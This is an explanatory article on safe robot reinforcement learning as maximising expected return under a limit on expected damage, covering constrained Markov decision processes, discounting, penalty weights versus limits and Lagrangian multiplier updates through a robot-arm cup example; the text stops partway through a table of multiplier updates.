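# Safe robot learning as maximising expected return under a limit on expected damage

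## Why does a robot that learns by trial and error need a limit on damage?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where the trials, or the behaviour learned from them, can do harm. Robots are the obvious case, since their errors affect real objects and sometimes people. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) proposed defining safe robot learning as the problem of maximising expected return while keeping expected damage under a set limit. Their stated reason was that a robot which keeps changing its own parameters might do a great deal of harm before it learns a good policy.

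### An arm and a full cup

Held and colleagues tested their idea on a robot arm that had to swirl a full cup in a horizontal circle without spilling. This example illustrates each of the basic terms.

The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to predict what can happen next. For the arm, it consists of the joints' angles and speeds and the direction in which the hand points. An *action* is whatever the robot can do in that state. Here it is a set of seven torques (turning forces), one for each joint, and the controller sends a new set to the motors every 50 milliseconds. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks the action. Held and colleagues used a small neural network that takes in the state and produces a bell curve for each torque. The controller draws the actual torque from that curve, so the same state can lead to slightly different movements.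 This variation is deliberate, because without it the robot would repeat what it already does and never find out whether something else works better.

After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that rises as the cup keeps closer to its circle. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1. For the cup task γ was 0.95 and each run lasted 200 steps, or ten seconds. A reward one second (20 steps) away then counts for about 36 per cent of its full value, and one five seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, warn that too small a γ produces short-sighted policies.

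Two runs of the same policy rarely give the same return, because the torques are partly random and the surroundings vary. The *expected* return is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a policy earns a return of 15 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Its expected return is 14. Ordinary reinforcement learning considers only expected return, so it ranks this policy above one that always earns 13.5, even if the arm flings the cup across the room in the tenth run. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out more generally that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily prevent rare but very bad outcomes.

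### Why the trials do harm

A learner that starts without knowledge of its task has to begin by moving almost at random. Often it takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. García and Fernández note that a helicopter learning to hover this way may crash constantly. They add that a cleverer way of choosing actions does not solve the problem by itself, because without outside knowledge the learner has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. The arm has to spill almonds to learn that tilting the cup spills them. Someone can sweep up the almonds and start the next run, but a crashed helicopter cannot take off again to continue learning.

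Wear on the robot itself is easy to underrate. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot, built from about 2,200 dollars in parts, that learns to walk from scratch in roughly an hour on the real machine. For one of its two learning algorithms, the team cut the opening phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. Repeated impacts wore down the tips of the robot's feet until the team fitted them with rubbery socks. A leg also broke during one learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed, and the team repaired it within ten minutes.

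Lupu and colleagues designed their robot to survive random exploration, with large motors for its size and joints that cannot drive one part of the body into another. Accidents with other robots can cost more. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) put the price of the iCub, a humanoid research robot, at around 250,000 euros and consider it too expensive and too fragile for risky behaviour. They add that learning algorithms tend to push a robot to its mechanical limits because the algorithms maximise only reward.

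The danger doesn't necessarily fade steadily as the robot improves, because each policy update is based on a limited sample of runs, which can be misleading. When Held and colleagues adapted their robot arm to a new setting, they updated the policy after every five runs, or fifty seconds of movement. The risk is greater with some families of algorithms. Kober and colleagues single out methods that learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. A small change in the policy can cause a large change in that estimate, which can in turn cause a large change in the policy. On a real robot, such jumps may lead to dangerous decisions. Methods that search only near the current policy change it more gradually, but they usually find only a local optimum.

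A robot's mechanics also change with temperature and wear, so Kober and colleagues expect that learning may never fully settle. A promise that the final policy will be safe is less useful if the robot may never reach one. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, therefore ask for safety both during learning and in the finished policy.

Recent systems learn in quite different ways and still have accidents. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes control programs for robots and turns its mistakes into rules for later programs. The paper reports that after one robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, the agent checked every base move against the area the base would sweep. After another robot drove its elbow into a camera, the agent kept to more natural arm postures. Both rules are sensible, but the agent adopted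 each one only after a collision.

### Rooms without people, and simulators

Laboratories often let a robot make its mistakes in an isolated space that contains nothing of importance. Held and colleagues accept that the risk there is minimal, but object that the space differs from the place where the robot will work. If a robot arm is meant to hand cups to people, a training room without people leaves out the most important part of the task, and behaviour that was harmless in the room may be dangerous outside it.

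Simulation goes further, since a simulated arm can spill a million cups without damaging anything, and modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel. It has also been by far the more successful remedy. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit it with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing. But every simulator approximates. It treats bodies as rigid when real ones bend, simplifies friction and contact, and usually ignores how parts age and how a battery's voltage drops under load. Simulated people follow predefined patterns and react in basic ways. A policy can earn a high return in simulation by exploiting these errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring it to the real world can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anybody nearby.

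How well a policy transfers from simulation to a real robot depends on the task. Kober and colleagues found that policies often transfer well when the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their example, a robot paddles a ball attached to the racket by an elastic string. The string keeps pulling the ball back, and the real task turned out to be easier than the simulated one. In pole balancing, however, a small discrepancy between simulation and reality grows quickly, and transferred policies often perform poorly. A full cup that the arm has to keep upright through active control looks closer to the pole.

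In a more recent experiment, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten that spanned a range of simulated walking speeds, and ran them on the real robot without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that had performed best in simulation came only sixth. A simulator can therefore be good enough to produce a working policy but not to identify the best one, so some learning on the real machine remains attractive. Held and colleagues had this situation in mind, in which a robot arrives with a policy from simulation that doesn't quite fit and has to adapt in a place where things can break.

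### Ideas before 2017

Researchers had worked on the problem for decades by the time of García and Fernández's survey, but the literature was still small. Brunke and colleagues put it at tens of publications around then and over a thousand by 2021. García and Fernández sorted the early work into two branches, according to whether a method changes what the learner maximises or how it explores.

Methods that change the exploration keep the same objective but use outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A teacher may supply demonstrations or give advice when the learner asks for it. The winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started its search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers, so it began in the relevant region and crashed less. García and Fernández caution that a good start is not enough, because the learner still has to explore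 from there to improve.

One way to change the objective is to rank policies by their worst case. The survey reproduces a 1994 example by Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. At worst, the first yields 44 and the second yields 310. A worst-case rule picks the second, and few people would disagree. But the same rule gives full weight to disasters so improbable that they may never occur, and it can make a learner too cautious to be useful. Other methods subtract a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return, from the expected return.

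The *constrained criterion*, as García and Fernández call it, is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep some expected quantity within a bound. The bound might be a minimum for the return itself or a maximum for its variance. Moldovan and Abbeel required that the robot be able, with a chosen probability, to get back to where it started. García and Fernández thought the criterion particularly suitable for risky tasks, but noted that the threshold is hard to choose and that the constraint doesn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also criticised existing methods for measuring risk by the return or its variance, which suits few dangerous tasks.

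Some robotics groups have put explicit safety constraints into learning. In 2016 Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues taught a tracked search-and-rescue rover to drive over a wooden pallet by tilting its flippers (*Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*). The reward was the distance covered in 30 seconds. A run counted as unsafe if the rover tipped over, hit something hard or struck an object with a delicate part such as a sensor, and the method limited the probability of such runs. When the researchers removed this limit, the share of safe runs in simulation fell to almost zero, because the fastest way over the pallet was to crash down on the far side.

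With the bound on, the share of safe runs was still below the required 80 per cent most of the time. A separate check protected the real rover. Before each real run, the researchers tested the policy in a deliberately pessimistic simulator and discarded it if it failed. The simulator could reject safe policies but was designed never to pass an unsafe one, which depends on how well its designers know the robot and the ground. The real runs were also useful, as the mean reward fell from 0.80 in simulation to 0.73 on the real rover, then rose to 0.85 after a further round of learning there.

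Papaspyros and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a damaged humanoid has to find a new way to crawl. Their algorithm scores each candidate movement by its expected improvement in speed multiplied by the probability that it satisfies the safety constraint, a limit on contact forces. In simulation, about 29 of 30 trials were unsafe without the constraint (the median over repeated runs). With it, fewer than 10 were unsafe for three of the four kinds of damage tested, and 14 for the other. The constraint greatly reduces the number of unsafe trials, but probably still leaves too many for the owner of a 250,000-euro robot.

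Held and colleagues placed their proposal under the constrained criterion, which counts damage separately from the return and lets the user choose the threshold. Counting damage separately answers the complaint about variance. They objected mainly that earlier constrained methods guaranteed the constraint only for the optimal policy, whereas a robot can break something at any update before that. This seems a fair description of the methods they cite, but it is less fair to robotics as a whole, since Pecka and colleagues screened every policy before the rover ran it. Held and colleagues added a way to keep the average damage under the limit from one update to the next without a trustworthy simulator. The robot starts with weak torques and gets stronger ones only as its record of safe behaviour allows.

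*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists constrained Markov decision processes, the mathematical models behind the constrained criterion, among the established ways to protect hardware while a robot explores, along with filters that block hazardous actions. Its own method uses simple geometric rules instead, on the grounds that the established systems often need special hardware and complex coordination between robots.

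## How is safe learning written as a constrained optimisation problem?

Held and colleagues state the problem in two lines:

maximise E[R | π]

subject to E[d | π] ≤ D_safe

Here π is the policy, R is the return, and d is the damage to the robot or its surroundings. E means the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". D_safe is a constant, chosen in advance, that sets the largest average damage allowed. Held and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should have fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles, or one per billion miles.

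A policy whose expected damage exceeds the limit is excluded, however high its expected return. The remaining policies are ranked by expected return alone, so staying far below the limit does not improve a policy's rank. If a policy with slightly more expected damage has a higher expected return and is still within the limit, it ranks above the safer one.

### What the average covers

Expected damage is an average over everything that can vary while the policy stays the same. Held and colleagues include randomness in the environment and the policy, and any other source of variation. Expected damage therefore depends on the setting as well as the policy, and it can change when the robot moves to another room even if its neural network stays the same.

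Damage is never negative and a harmless run counts as zero, so the robot cannot offset damage in one place with negative damage in another. A limit of exactly zero on expected damage would therefore forbid damage altogether (leaving aside events of probability zero), because numbers that are never negative average zero only if they are all zero. Held and colleagues allow the limit, D_safe, to be set arbitrarily close to zero, but they assume that a robot in an uncertain world, trained in an imperfect simulator, will occasionally break its safety condition.

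They describe the result as safe learning "in a probabilistic sense". The limit is on average damage, not on the probability of an accident. Suppose one policy always causes damage of 0.5, and another causes damage of 50 one time in a hundred and none otherwise. Both have an expected damage of 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 allows both. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, make the same point about policies whose costs have equal averages but different spreads.

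A limit on average damage also limits the probability of large damage, but only loosely. If expected damage is at most 0.5, damage of 5 or more can occur at most a tenth of the time, since anything more frequent would by itself push the average over 0.5. When damage can only be 0 or 1, its average equals the probability that it is 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes using this by setting damage to 1 when the robot enters a failure state, such as having fallen over, and to 0 otherwise. Apart from discounting, expected damage is then the probability of failure.

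A robot can enter an unsafe state several times in a run, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of having any. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability with a limit on the expected number, which is easier to handle. A policy that averages no more than 0.01 unsafe steps per run has at most a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe run. However, the limit on the expected number can be far too strict. A robot that has one unsafe run in a hundred, but spends 50 steps of that run in an unsafe state, averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run. It fails the limit of 0.01 even though it meets a 1 per cent limit on the probability of an unsafe run.

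### From a broken condition to a bound on damage

To apply the limit, the robot needs a way to tell what might cause damage. Held and colleagues use a safety condition, u(s) ≤ u_lim, where u(s) is a number calculated from the state s. For the cup, u(s) is the angle between the hand and the vertical, and u_lim is the largest angle at which the arm can hold the cup without risking a spill. They assume that damage can occur only when the robot breaks this condition.

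Write p_u for the unsafety rate, the probability that the condition is broken. Expected damage then splits into two parts:

E[d] = p_u · E[d | broken] + (1 − p_u) · E[d | kept]

By assumption E[d | kept] is zero, so the second term disappears. The average damage when the condition is broken cannot exceed the maximum damage in that case, d_max. Hence:

E[d] = p_u · E[d | broken] ≤ p_u · d_max

If p_u = 0.1 and d_max = 3, expected damage is at most 0.3, which is within the limit of 0.5 that Held and colleagues used for most of their simulations. The true figure may be much lower. For example, it is 0.1 if a broken condition causes damage of 1 on average. With d_max = 3, the robot could break its condition on up to one step in six before the bound reached 0.5.

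Held and colleagues replace the original limit on expected damage with a stricter one, p_u · d_max ≤ D_safe, so that nobody has to assess the damage after each run. The unsafety rate, p_u, is the share of time steps on which the hand tilted too far, counted from the robot's own record of its hand angles. Any policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the original, but some acceptable policies fail it. For example, a robot that breaks its condition on 30 per cent of steps, with average damage of 1 when it does, has an expected damage of 0.3. If d_max is 3, the bound is 0.9, so the stricter limit rejects an acceptable policy whenever D_safe is at least 0.3 but below 0.9.

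The bound is valid only if damage never happens while the condition holds. When an arm swings an upright cup into a computer screen, the condition still holds, so the damage counts as zero. If such accidents cause average damage of 0.5 on the 90 per cent of steps when the hand is upright, they add 0.45 to the expected damage, which can then reach 0.75 even though the bound is 0.3. The bound also fails if the robot can do more damage than d_max, its supposed maximum. Held and colleagues tie d_max to how much torque the joints may apply, so their method can reduce it by lowering the torque limit.

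### The constrained Markov decision process

Mathematicians had already studied this type of problem in detail. Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of each starting state and each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

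A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs and a limit for each. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. They total each cost over a run in the same way as the reward:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

A policy is feasible if its expected total is within the limit. With a single cost, the set of feasible policies is:

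Π_safe = {π : E[C | π] ≤ D_safe}

The solution is the policy in this set with the highest expected return. If there are several costs, such as spillage and strain on the motors, a feasible policy has to meet the limit on each one, so low spillage cannot make up for too much strain.

The damage problem is the case with one cost, the damage done at each step. The bound from the previous section can also be written in this form, with a cost of d_max for each step on which the condition is broken and zero for every other step.

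In a CMDP, the cost is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state, but the same bump may crack a cup one day and not the next. We can therefore use the average damage from that bump as the cost. This loses nothing because the limit is on average damage, though it would lose a great deal if the limit were on the worst cases. Damage can also depend on history, as when a joint breaks after many knocks. The state must then include the wear, or the Markov property fails.

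Achiam and colleagues let costs take any value, including negative ones. Wachi and colleagues restrict them to between 0 and 1, and note that their proofs rely on costs not being negative. This matters because a running total of non-negative costs can never fall. One can therefore treat the limit as a budget for the run and subtract each cost as it occurs. To keep the whole run within the budget, every step's cost has to fit into what is left. With negative costs, the robot could exceed the budget early and still get back within it later.

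A damage limit can also make it worthwhile to act at random. Suppose the arm can swirl the cup fast, for an expected return of 10 and expected damage of 1, or slowly, for a return of 4 and no damage. Under a limit of 0.5, always swirling fast is not feasible. But an arm that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 7 and expected damage of 0.5, so it beats the slow swirl and meets the limit. Expected damage falls because the arm swirls fast less often, though each fast swirl is still as harmful.

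*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 mathematics paper, shows that an optimal policy needs little of this randomness. If any policy satisfies the limits, there is an optimal one that follows the same rule at every time step and, beyond one action per state, uses at most one extra action for each limit. With a single damage limit, this policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state. The proof assumes that the states can be numbered one by one, which isn't possible for continuous joint angles, so the result can guide work on a robot arm but isn't guaranteed to hold there.

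Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming finds the optimal policy for small problems with known probabilities. Problems in robotics are rarely small and their probabilities are rarely known, so the algorithm has to search for a good policy by trial. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that constrained reinforcement learning become the main formalism for research on safe exploration. Kushwaha and colleagues report that constrained Markov decision processes have since become the most common approach.

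### Per step, per run or discounted

A damage limit of 0.5 can be strict or loose, depending on the period it covers. Held and colleagues measure the unsafety rate as a fraction of time steps, so their limit applies to the average step. Over a run of 200 steps, an average of 0.5 per step allows a total of 200 × 0.5 = 100, so applying the 0.5 limit to the whole run instead would make it 200 times stricter.

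CMDPs usually apply the limit to a discounted total. Kim and Oh write it as a per-step figure divided by 1 − γ, because steady damage of 0.5 on every step, discounted without end, adds up to:

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 this comes to 10. Ending the run after 200 steps makes almost no difference, because the later steps would have added less than 0.001.

So damage of 0.5 per step, 100 per run and 10 as a discounted total all describe the same steady policy, but they are not interchangeable when a policy's damage is uneven. In the table below, one policy causes no damage for 100 steps and then damage of 3 on each of the remaining 100. Another causes damage of 3 on each of the first four steps and none after that.

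| Policy | Average per step | Total over 200 steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Steady damage of 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Damage of 3 on the last 100 steps | 1.5 | 300 | 0.35 |
| Damage of 3 on the first 4 steps | 0.06 | 12 | 11.1 |

The policy with late damage easily meets the discounted limit, with a total under 4 per cent of it, even though it causes three times the permitted damage. The policy with early damage exceeds the discounted limit while causing about an eighth of the permitted damage. At γ = 0.95, damage at step 100 is counted at about 0.6 per cent of its size, and the first 60 steps, which take up three of the cup task's ten seconds, carry 95 per cent of the total weight.

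Discounting makes some sense for reward because it encourages the robot to get on with the task. It's harder to justify for damage, since a cup that breaks in the eighth second is as broken as one that breaks in the first. Wachi and colleagues give damage its own discount factor, so a user can set it closer to 1 than the one for reward. With a factor of 0.999, damage at step 100 counts for about 90 per cent of its size.

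However, the formula for an endless run now turns damage of 0.5 per step into a limit of 500, which is too loose for short runs. A run of 200 steps at a steady 0.5 has a discounted total of only about 91, so a limit of 500 would let the robot average about 2.8 per step. When runs are short and the discount factor is close to 1, the user has to calculate the limit by summing the discounted damage over the actual number of steps.

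A limit "per step" can mean two things. Held and colleagues average damage over all the steps, so quiet periods can offset bad ones. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which expected damage has to be within the limit at every time step. The policy with four harmful steps at the start would break this stricter limit at each of those steps, although its average over the run is only 0.06.

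### The final policy, or every policy along the way

Learning produces a series of policies: π₀, with which the robot starts, then π₁, π₂ and so on after each update. One can ask that only the last of them meet the limit:

E[d | π_final] ≤ D_safe

Or one can ask it of all of them:

E[d | π_k] ≤ D_safe for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Held and colleagues require the limit on expected damage to hold before convergence (the point at which further updates hardly change the policy) as well as after it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and four successive policies have expected damage of 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The final policy meets the limit, but the robot has already run three policies that exceed it.

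Some researchers compare algorithms by their average damage over all of training. This counts early harm but lets later caution offset it. If the robot in the example then ran 20 more policies with expected damage of 0.3, its average over training would fall to 0.43. That is within the limit of 0.5, even though the expected damage of its first policy was four times the limit.

Keeping every policy within the limit is much harder than keeping only the last one there. When a robot learns from scratch, nothing ensures that even its first policy, π₀, is feasible. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as a safe initial policy or a robot whose movements are well behaved.

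Engineers can test a final policy, reject it and continue training. But if the robot must never run an infeasible policy, the algorithm has to judge each new policy before the robot uses it. It has to estimate the new policy's damage from data that the old policy collected, which Achiam and colleagues note is known to be difficult. A slightly faster swirl may tilt the cup in ways that never occurred under the old policy, so the data contain little information about them.

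A robot that starts with a feasible policy can stay within the limit by never updating it, but then it learns nothing. Improving the policy without leaving the feasible set is harder. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that provably stays within the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice. The algorithm they propose takes larger steps and is guaranteed only to stay near the limit. The table of algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' survey lists it as having no safety guarantee, either during or after training. This seems a strict reading, but it is a fair warning to anyone who needs the limit to hold exactly.

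Small steps may also fail to reach the best policy. A slow swirl and a fast one might both be feasible while the speeds in between make the cup slosh over. An algorithm that starts with the slow swirl, changes it gradually and keeps every policy feasible would then never reach the fast one. If only the final policy must be feasible, the algorithm can pass through the speeds in between.

Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms that limit total damage are usually designed to meet that limit once training has converged, while those with guarantees during training typically limit the damage at each step. Methods that enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty for damage from the reward generally guarantee only that the final policy meets it.

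A robot that learns from a fixed set of recorded data does no damage during training because it does not move, but the expected damage from its first real run must still be within the limit.

Even a limit on every policy does not cap the total damage from learning. With five runs of 200 steps per update and a limit of 0.5 per step, each policy may cause expected damage of 500 before the next update. After a hundred updates, the permitted total is 50,000. An owner who wants to limit repair costs would have to limit the number of updates as well, or lower D_safe.

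### When no policy is feasible

Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one feasible policy exists. If none does, the problem has no solution, and this is a realistic possibility. A limit of zero expected damage can be impossible to meet for a policy that draws its torques from a bell curve, because every torque then has some chance of being chosen, including damaging ones. Several limits can also conflict, so that each can be met alone but no policy meets them all.

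A feasible policy is easier to find when doing nothing is safe. An arm that can lock its joints with an empty hand probably has at least one feasible policy, though a useless one, but a helicopter in the air can't safely do nothing. Held and colleagues make the starting policy feasible by keeping the initial torques weak. Under their assumptions about damage, expected damage would be below the limit even if the arm broke its safety condition on every step.

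A milder form of the problem arises when feasible policies exist but the robot cannot reach one in its next update, perhaps because a bad estimate led it outside the feasible set and the size of each update is restricted. Achiam and colleagues then ignore the reward and change the policy in whatever direction reduces expected damage fastest, until the policy is back within the limit. Kim and Oh do much the same. By then the robot has already run at least one policy that exceeds the limit, so the recovery step corrects a breach of the requirement that every policy stay within the limit, but does not prevent it. If no feasible policy exists, the recovery step can only reduce expected damage towards the lowest value it can find, and somebody has to raise the limit, change the task or build a gentler robot.

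## How does the constrained problem differ from unconstrained reinforcement learning?

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises only expected return. To account for damage, a designer can subtract a penalty for it from the reward or, as Held and colleagues did, set a limit on expected damage. These two approaches sometimes lead to the same policy, but they can also lead to different ones, as a small example shows.

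Take the fast and slow swirls again, but let the fast one cause expected damage of 2 instead of 1. Fast still earns 10, slow still earns 4 without damage, and the limit is still 0.5. The arm picks a speed at the start of each run, and p is the probability that it picks fast. Then:

expected return = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

expected damage = 2p

With reward alone, the arm always swirls fast, and its expected damage is four times the limit. Under the limit, 2p can be at most 0.5, so the best feasible policy swirls fast in a quarter of the runs and earns 5.5. With a penalty, the arm maximises return minus λ times damage, where λ is the penalty weight:

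4 + 6p − λ · 2p = 4 + (6 − 2λ)p

The score rises with p when λ is below 3, so the arm always swirls fast, and falls with p when λ is above 3, so the arm always swirls slowly. When λ is exactly 3, every value of p gives the same score.

| Set-up | What the designer specifies about damage | Resulting policy | Return | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Nothing | Always fast | 10 | 2 |
| Reward minus λ × damage, λ below 3 | An exchange rate | Always fast | 10 | 2 |
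| Reward minus λ × damage, λ above 3 | An exchange rate | Always slow | 4 | 0 |
| Reward under a limit | A tolerated amount | Fast in a quarter of runs | 5.5 | 0.5 |

No value of λ makes the learner prefer the best feasible policy to all the others.

### Exchange rates and tolerated amounts

The penalty weight is how much return the designer would give up to avoid one unit of damage. It contains no information about the limit. The tipping point is 3 because swirling fast adds 6 to the return and 2 to the damage, and it would still be 3 if the limit were 0.2 or 1.5.

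With a fixed λ, making the task safer can increase expected damage. Suppose the designer sets λ to 4, so the arm always swirls slowly and causes no damage. A sturdier cup then reduces the damage of a fast swirl from 2 to 1. Fast now scores 10 − 4 = 6 and slow still scores 4, so the arm switches to fast. Its expected damage rises from 0 to 1, twice the limit of 0.5. If the arm were constrained by that limit instead, it would swirl fast in half of the runs, and expected damage would stay at 0.5.

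The right weight also depends on units. Multiplying all the rewards by ten means λ must also grow tenfold to have the same effect, but the damage limit stays the same. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about deep learning in general and add that a weight that works for one task may fail on another. Designers therefore find a weight by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one example, it took seven runs to find a suitable weight for training a neural network with at least half its parameters equal to zero, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can solve the same problem in one. On a real robot, extra runs take time, and each run with too small a weight also causes the damage that the designer wanted to avoid.

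Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalty weights on grounds of accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement too, but it can look like routine tuning.

Advocates of constraints still accept penalties for soft preferences. If a broken cup costs a known sum and nobody minds paying it, the designer already has an exchange rate between damage and return, and a limit could rule out profitable runs for no good reason. A limit is more suitable when somebody has decided how much damage is acceptable but has no particular price in mind for it.

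Ramirez and colleagues also exempt an older kind of penalty, which applies only to damage above the limit. In the cup example, a penalty of ρ times the excess, 2p − 0.5, makes p = 0.25 the best choice for any ρ above 3. If the designer squares the excess first, expected damage settles at 0.5 + 1.5/ρ, which is 0.6 for ρ = 15 and 0.51 for ρ = 150. It approaches the limit of 0.5 only as ρ grows without bound. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, very large values of ρ amplify the noise in the learning signal and can make the policy too cautious.

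The version without squaring works in this example, but the excess depends on average damage over all runs. The learner therefore can't work out the penalty for a single step from what happened on that step, as it could with an ordinary reward.

### Why the best policy may be random

In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one optimal policy takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. A robot that explores by acting at random could therefore stop doing so once it had found that policy. Under a limit on expected damage, the best policy may itself need to be random. For example, if a robot arm has only two speeds, one below the damage limit and one above it, the arm can use its full damage allowance only by mixing them.

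A limit on expected damage is a strange kind of safety for the people around the robot, because the slow runs don't protect someone who stands next to the arm during a fast one. An owner who refuses to let the arm choose at random has to settle for the slow swirl, which has an expected return 1.5 lower.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that the loss from ruling out random policies can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. He still sees why engineers avoid them, since random choices make it harder to explain a system and to hold anybody accountable. Ruling them out also makes the mathematics harder, because checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of states grows.

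A limit on average damage also makes the best behaviour in one situation depend on how often the robot faces other, unrelated situations. In an ordinary problem, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how often the robot starts there. Suppose the arm spends half of its runs on a harmless job, such as wiping a table, and the limit covers all of its runs. Expected damage is then 0.5 × 2p, so p, the probability that the arm swirls fast when it holds a cup, can rise from a quarter to a half just because the arm spends more time wiping tables. Szepesvári proves the general point with a two-state example, in which the best probability of each action changes with the probability of starting in each state.

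Robots may be able to avoid deliberate randomness. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) build on earlier proofs that a policy that always takes the same action in a given state is good enough when states are continuous and no single state has a positive probability. They consider this a mild condition, since physical systems usually contain some noise. That noise can replace a deliberately random choice. For example, a robot arm swirling a cup could swirl fast whenever the cup's starting angle falls in a range that comes up a quarter of the time. An engineer could replay the recorded angle and get the same choice, though a bystander would find the arm as unpredictable as if it had chosen at random.

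### Solving a small problem exactly

When a problem has few states and somebody knows all the probabilities, a computer can find the best mixture directly. The trick is to search over how often the robot does each thing instead of searching over policies. Let x(s, a) be the share of time that the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Write r(s, a) and d(s, a) for the reward and the average damage from that action, μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The problem becomes:

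maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) D_safe

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0

The equation in the third line requires the time spent in a state to match how often the robot starts there plus how often it arrives from elsewhere. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares of time add up to 1.

Every line is a weighted sum of the unknown shares, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Szepesvári goes through the proof that some memoryless policy can reproduce the shares of any policy, even one that uses its whole history. Policies with the same shares have the same return and the same damage, so the memoryless policy performs equally well.

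The cup example has a single decision, so the shares are the fractions of fast and slow runs. The programme maximises 10x_fast + 4x_slow, subject to x_fast + x_slow = 1 and 2x_fast ≤ 0.5. The solution is x_fast = 0.25.

The linear programme has one unknown for every pair of state and action. The real arm has seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, and dividing each into just ten levels gives 100 trillion states. The linear programme is therefore useful mainly for small test problems and for proofs.

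### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

For larger problems, the usual approach keeps the penalty but lets the algorithm set its weight. It starts from the *Lagrangian*, which combines the return and the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[R | π] − λ(E[d | π] − D_safe), with λ ≥ 0

In this role, λ is called a multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If a policy is within the limit, the lowest value of L is its expected return, which occurs at λ = 0. The solution to the constrained problem is therefore the policy with the highest minimum value of L over λ.

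With λ held fixed, the term λ · D_safe is a constant, and maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward of r − λd at each step. The algorithm can therefore alternate between two jobs. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it measures the policy's average damage, d̂, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d̂ − D_safe))

The number η is a step size. If damage exceeds the limit, λ rises and the penalty for damage increases. If damage is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

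Suppose that λ has reached 2.7 in the cup example, η is 1, and the arm learns the best policy for each new λ before the next update.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Expected damage | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | Always fast | 2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | Always slow | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | Always slow | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | Always slow | 0 | −0.5 |

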